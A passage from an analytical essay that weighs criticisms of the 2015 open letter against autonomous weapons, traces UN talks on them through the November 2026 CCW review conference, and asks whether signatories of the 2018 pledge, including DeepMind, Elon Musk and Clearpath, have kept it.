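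The critics begin with the definition. They see the letter's opening sentence as a cut-down version of the Pentagon's 2012 definition, which covers weapons that, "once activated", can act without "further" human involvement, including weapons that a supervisor can override. The missing words matter because they answer Galliott's point that a human is always involved somewhere. Someone switches the weapon on, and the dispute is about what happens afterwards. Russell's 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology uses the fuller wording. The criticism was fair, but the wording is easy to fix and the rest of the argument doesn't change.

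Their more damaging complaint is that the letter treats "autonomous weapons", "AI weapons" and "AI arms" as the same thing. A missile can use AI to plan its route without being autonomous, and an autopilot may use no AI. The signatories warn of a race in AI weapons but propose to ban only offensive autonomous ones, so the ban could succeed completely while the wider race continued.

Ganascia and colleagues also doubt the comparison with chemists and biologists. They point out that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene during the First World War, and that the ban grew out of public horror at the results rather than scientists' objections. Many leading physicists likewise worked in nuclear weapons laboratories. The signatories had claimed only that chemists and biologists broadly supported the later agreements, and the scientists who wrote to President Johnson in 1966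 are an example. But there were exceptions even to this, such as the American Chemical Society, which campaigned in the 1920s against US ratification of the Geneva Protocol, the treaty against using poison gas. For chemical weapons, at least, most of the scientists' opposition came after the public horror, whereas the signatories were asking their own field to object beforehand.

The letter predicted that a push by any major power would start a global arms race, and that autonomous weapons would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. Ganascia and colleagues find each prediction plausible alone but the pair "jointly implausible". They reason that if only major powers can develop the weapons, development must be very expensive, and expensive weapons do not spread quickly to poor countries and armed groups. Nuclear weapons, for example, set off an arms race but spread to only a few countries.

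This reasoning depends on a premise that the signatories never stated, that only major powers can develop the weapons. The letter says that one major power would be enough to start a race, which does not rule out others joining. The reasoning also equates the cost of designing a weapon with the price of a copy. A superpower's army was the first to adopt the Kalashnikov, for example, but factories around the world then copied it. The gap is even wider for software, because a copy costs almost nothing.

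Ganascia and colleagues then concede most of what the signatories need for their argument. They accept that civilian information technology companies are now ahead of military industry. If the makers of phones and cars have already paid to develop the cameras, chips and image recognition, a small company can build a weapon from them without a rich state's backing. They also write that cheap and widespread weapons would give the major powers a strong incentive to keep "a step ahead", which describes an arms race. So the two predictions are compatible and could reinforce each other.

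But the same concession also causes problems for the signatories. If cheap autonomous weapons can grow out of civilian technology, they may spread even if the major powers never race. An agreement among those powers would then remove only one cause of the spread. This worry is more than theoretical, because the self-targeting drones reported so far come from a Ukrainian company and from Russian engineers using small commercial computers.

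The three critics called the letter's quadcopter example "more fitting for the tabloid press" and were too confident that technical problems would delay such weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". They asked, for instance, how a machine could tell child soldiers from children playing at war in photographs when people cannot. That is a good reason to think the weapons would break the law, but not to think that nobody would build them. A drone that attacks anything in an area does not need to tell a child from a soldier, and the critics themselves remarked that people who wage dirty wars may not care about precision.

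They finally consider whether caution alone could justify a ban, as a safeguard against an unlikely catastrophe. They reject the idea, quoting a 2009 book by Wallach and Colin Allen, who did not think speculative dangers justified stopping AI research. By 2015 Wallach was arguing for a ban on autonomous weapons, which is consistent with the book's position because a government can prohibit a weapon without halting AI research.

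### Whether the United States already had a moratorium

Ganascia and colleagues also thought a ban was unnecessary because one already existed. They write that Defense Department Directive 3000.09 imposed a ten-year moratorium in 2012 on developing and using autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and that states "are not racing ahead" to deploy offensive ones.

The directive was not a moratorium. When the department issued it, the Federation of American Scientists reported that its guidelines were meant to reduce the risk of failures that lead to unintended attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons did not need the special approval the directive introduced. The ten-year figure probably comes from a clause under which the directive would expire in November 2022 unless the department renewed it.

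Under the current version, from January 2023, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons in advance. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the update, said it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Walsh had made a similar mistake in 2015, when he listed the Defense Department among the supporters of a ban, "for the time being", so both sides had mistaken a review process for a prohibition.

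President Donald Trump ordered the department to revise the directive by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

The claim that states were not racing ahead was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for the command (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This is good evidence of a hurry to field autonomous systems, but weaker evidence of a hurry to field weapons that choose human targets, because "autonomous" may not mean the same thing in the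 command's name as in the letter.

### The dispute over "Slaughterbots"

In November 2017 FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which palm-sized drones recognise their victims and kill them with a small explosive charge to the head. Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the 2012 directive, replied in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film worked as propaganda but failed as an argument. He accepted that the technology was possible but disputed four other assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce such drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work, that states could not keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could mount large coordinated attacks. He noted that chicken wire would stop the drones in the film. Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark answered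 him point by point. In CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), Scharre wrote that the remaining disagreement was as much about politics and institutions as about engineering. He expected armed groups to launch larger and more autonomous drone attacks, citing 13 homemade drones that had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria, but he did not expect them to reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction. The war in Ukraine has since supported each side in part. Soldiers there hang nets over roads to stop drones, much as Scharre suggested, but small drones still kill a great many of them. Scharre has been right about terrorists so far, since no armed group is known to have carried out an attack like the one in the film.

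## What governments and signatories have done since

Eleven years after the 2015 letter, no treaty bans or restricts autonomous weapons. Governments have held talks about them year after year, and in November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks for two more years. It is harder to tell whether the signatories have kept their promise, because much of the relevant work is secret.

### From the first expert meeting to the General Assembly

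The expert group addressed in the founders' letter finally met in November 2017 and has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the CCW's members adopted 11 non-binding guiding principles by consensus, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them.

Supporters of a treaty hoped for more from the CCW's review conference in December 2021, but Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The group's mandate, reprinted by the United Nations (2022), was only to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 the members asked for something more definite, "a set of elements of an instrument", but left open what kind of instrument, according to the United Nations (2025).

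Some states had meanwhile taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023, more than 150 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. According to a United Nations record of the debate, one delegation had objected that the draft was meant to undermine the expert group, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject. A further resolution led to consultations in New York, where the expert group's Dutch chair briefed participants (in den Bosch, in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*). These resolutions asked for reports and discussions, not a ban. The United States voted for the first one while still opposing a treaty.

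The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. By then 76 states wanted to start negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them belong to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for negotiations to begin.

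### The review conference of November 2026

The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating new rules, and the conference considered a plan for a legally binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. Halfway through the week, the campaign published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, puts the number of supporters at around 100 and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents.

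Russia began by blocking the agenda on the Monday, and the conference had to cancel some of its formal meetings. The day before, Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to the custom of letting observers such as the European Union speak. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia used the same tactic two years earlier, refusing to confirm the rules of procedure for that year's meeting unless the others restricted observers.

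*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the drafting, including the successive wordings. Løvold is not neutral, because he works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the key parts of the proposal in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand.

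The majority then made concessions through the night. The protocol became an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text contained neither phrase and used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate".

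The members have until 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They will start in 2027 without having decided what it should prohibit or whether it will be binding. It could be a treaty or a political declaration like the one France and Germany proposed in 2017.

Løvold blames both the United States and Russia, saying they had gradually weakened the text. But in his account of the final night, only Russia refused the word "negotiate", and Farge also attributes the weak result to Russian opposition. The United States may not have needed to use its veto, because Russia was already using its own.

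The consensus rule let Russia stop a treaty, and it also gave the majority a reason to keep weakening its own proposal, since the alternative was to leave Geneva with nothing. The same rule will apply to whatever the members draft by 2028, so those who made concessions this time may get nothing in return.

The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement for humanitarian disarmament. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Farge it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". According to ABC News, Tegmark said states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". In a statement for FLI, he blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement".

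Tegmark is right about binding law. The members' task has become a little more concrete since 2021, moving from "possible measures" to "elements of an instrument" to "an instrument", which is some progress for a body that works by consensus. But the 2021 task already used the verb "elaborate", and the states that objected to a treaty then have conceded nothing on whether an instrument should be legally binding.

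Some observers and former military officers now say that states should consider negotiating outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s when they could not agree on a full ban inside it. A treaty among willing states could probably be finished sooner and include stronger rules. But it would not suit the argument of the 2015 letter, which was about an arms race among major military powers. If the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, the treaty could stigmatise the weapons, but its members would still fear falling behind.

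### Did the letters influence the talks?

Walsh's claim that the 2015 letter helped to bring about the expert group fits the order of events, but the timing is weak evidence for it. Digital Watch describes the group as a way to build on the informal expert meetings, which had begun before the letter. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) includes the decision to set up the group. Members adopted it eight months before the founders' letter, so that letter cannot have led to the group.

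The evidence for the 2018 pledge is no better. Its page lists 30 countries that support a ban, but the Future of Life Institute introduces the list with the words "Independent from this pledge". The campaign had already counted 26 such countries in April 2018, three months before the pledge was launched.

The letters probably brought publicity to talks that were already under way, and may have made it easier for some governments to support a ban. There is little sign that they changed the position of any state that has blocked one. Good evidence of influence would be a government explaining that the researchers had changed its position, or a delegation taking up the founders' offer of technical advice. In 2018, Kane knew of no delegation that had taken up the offer. The organisers did gain a lasting place in the public debate, and news agencies still ask Tegmark for his assessment when a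 conference ends.

### What would count as breaking the pledge

Signers of the 2015 and 2017 letters promised nothing about their own work, so building weapons later would not break a promise made in either letter. DroneXL (2026) contrasts Musk's present business with the 2015 letter, which it presents as his moral red line. That is a charge of inconsistency, since a charge that a signer broke a promise has to rest on the 2018 pledge.

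The pledge binds only its signatories, who include DeepMind but not its parent company, Google, and Musk but not SpaceX. An individual who signed is still bound when acting through a company. A chief executive who enters his company in a weapons contest is taking part in it himself, whereas an engineer who signed is hardly responsible for a contract in another department.

The type of weapon matters just as much. A signatory may sell an army satellites, office software, remotely piloted drones or missiles without breaking the pledge, as long as a person selects the targets. The hardest cases involve general-purpose AI, which a customer could buy for another purpose and then build into a weapon. The pledge does not specify how much a supplier must know before its sale counts as "support". On a fair reading, the supplier must know, or have good reason to suspect, that the customer will use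 the product in an autonomous weapon.

Nobody monitors whether the signatories keep the 2018 pledge. Military contracts are often classified, so the lack of a proven breach is only weak evidence that they have kept it.

### Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

In June 2018, a month before the launch of the pledge and after the staff protests over Project Maven, Google promised in its new AI principles not to build AI for weapons. This promise was separate from the pledge and broader, because it also covered weapons that people aim. Google removed it on 4 February 2025. The revised principles instead commit the company to appropriate human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change on Google's blog that day. They argued that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead,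 and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

In 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, DroneXL reports. In December the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff a special version of Google's Gemini model, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

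Google's decision to drop its own rule did not breach the pledge, because DeepMind had signed it and Google had not. But the two are less separate than they were in 2018, when DeepMind was a research subsidiary in London. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory to form Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, the model that the Pentagon uses.

This still does not breach the pledge. A chatbot for military staff is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and neither the contract nor the website shows that DeepMind has helped to build one. If a customer let Gemini choose human targets, and DeepMind knew, the pledge would apply directly.

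Hassabis has changed his public position on military work in general. His reasons support helping the armed forces of democracies, and they are compatible with believing that no machine should decide whom to kill. Some of his staff have broader objections. In May 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations, Time magazine reported that August. The pledge matters more than it did in 2018 because, now that Google has dropped its rule, it is the stricter public promise still attached to DeepMind's name.

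### Elon Musk

The case against Musk is stronger. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software that turns spoken orders into instructions for a swarm of drones. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, Manson reported in *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* (Bloomberg, February) that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI are among the few entrants selected. The contest's five phases start with software and end with real-life tests. Later stages include "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". A defence official said in the announcement that how people and machines interact would directly affect the systems' "lethality", which suggests that the drones are for attack.

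Neither company answered Manson's request for comment. When Musk announced the merger of the two companies that month, he said nothing about weapons.

In the same contest, OpenAI supports a bid by another company, Applied Intuition, that limits OpenAI's technology to translating commanders' orders. The technology would not fly the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. OpenAI also said it would make sure any use complied with its own policy. Manson's sources expected SpaceX and xAI, by contrast, to work on the whole project.

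The reported facts do not quite establish that Musk wants to develop "killer drones", though Tangermann concludes this in *SpaceX Angling for Military Contract to Produce Drone Swarms* and quotes the pledge against him. The swarm may fly itself towards a target that a person chose, and a person may have to approve each strike. In that case the pledge would not cover the drones. If the finished software searches for people and attacks them without such approval, Musk will have broken his promise, because he leads the company building it. Several of Manson's sources worried that generative AI might turn speech into operational decisions with no human involved.

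On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth named Musk co-director of Project Meridian, a study of the technology that American forces will need in future wars, with Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril, and the politician Newt Gingrich. Autonomy is among the fields it names, and the directors are to propose ways to start developing, testing and fielding the weapons they identify (Stanciuc, 2026, *Project Meridian*). Their findings are due by 28 January 2027. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, criticises the arrangement for letting contractors plan purchases from which they could profit.

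Musk would break the 2018 pledge if he recommended that the United States field weapons that select and kill people by themselves, even if SpaceX never made one, because advice is a form of support. Recommending more drones would not be enough to break it. Hegseth said in a January speech at SpaceX, which the U.S. Department of War published, that Musk often stresses the importance of long-range drones, but these can have human operators. The public part of the Meridian report may therefore provide better evidence of Musk's position than the contest has so far.

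### Signatories who held to their position

Clearpath Robotics, which signed the pledge and whose founders signed the 2017 letter, had the most obvious commercial reason not to. It was selling robots to armed forces when it came out against killer robots in 2014, and it said then that it had more to lose than others by asking for whole lines of research to be closed. It is not clear that the company lost any contracts as a result. The US company Rockwell Automation bought Clearpath in 2023, so here too the pledge binds a subsidiary but not its owner.

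Other signatories used their professional standing to put pressure on colleagues. In early 2018 the South Korean university KAIST opened a research centre on military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Walsh organised a boycott, and more than 50 researchers, including Hinton and Bengio, said they would not visit or work with the university. KAIST's president replied within days that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott. The threat worked because a university depends on foreign colleagues much more than a company whose main customer is the Pentagon does.

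In February 2026 Anthropic, a company founded three years after the pledge, refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The refusal put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. Its objection to autonomous weapons was narrower than the signatories', since it argued that present AI is not reliable enough for them and did not rule them out for good.
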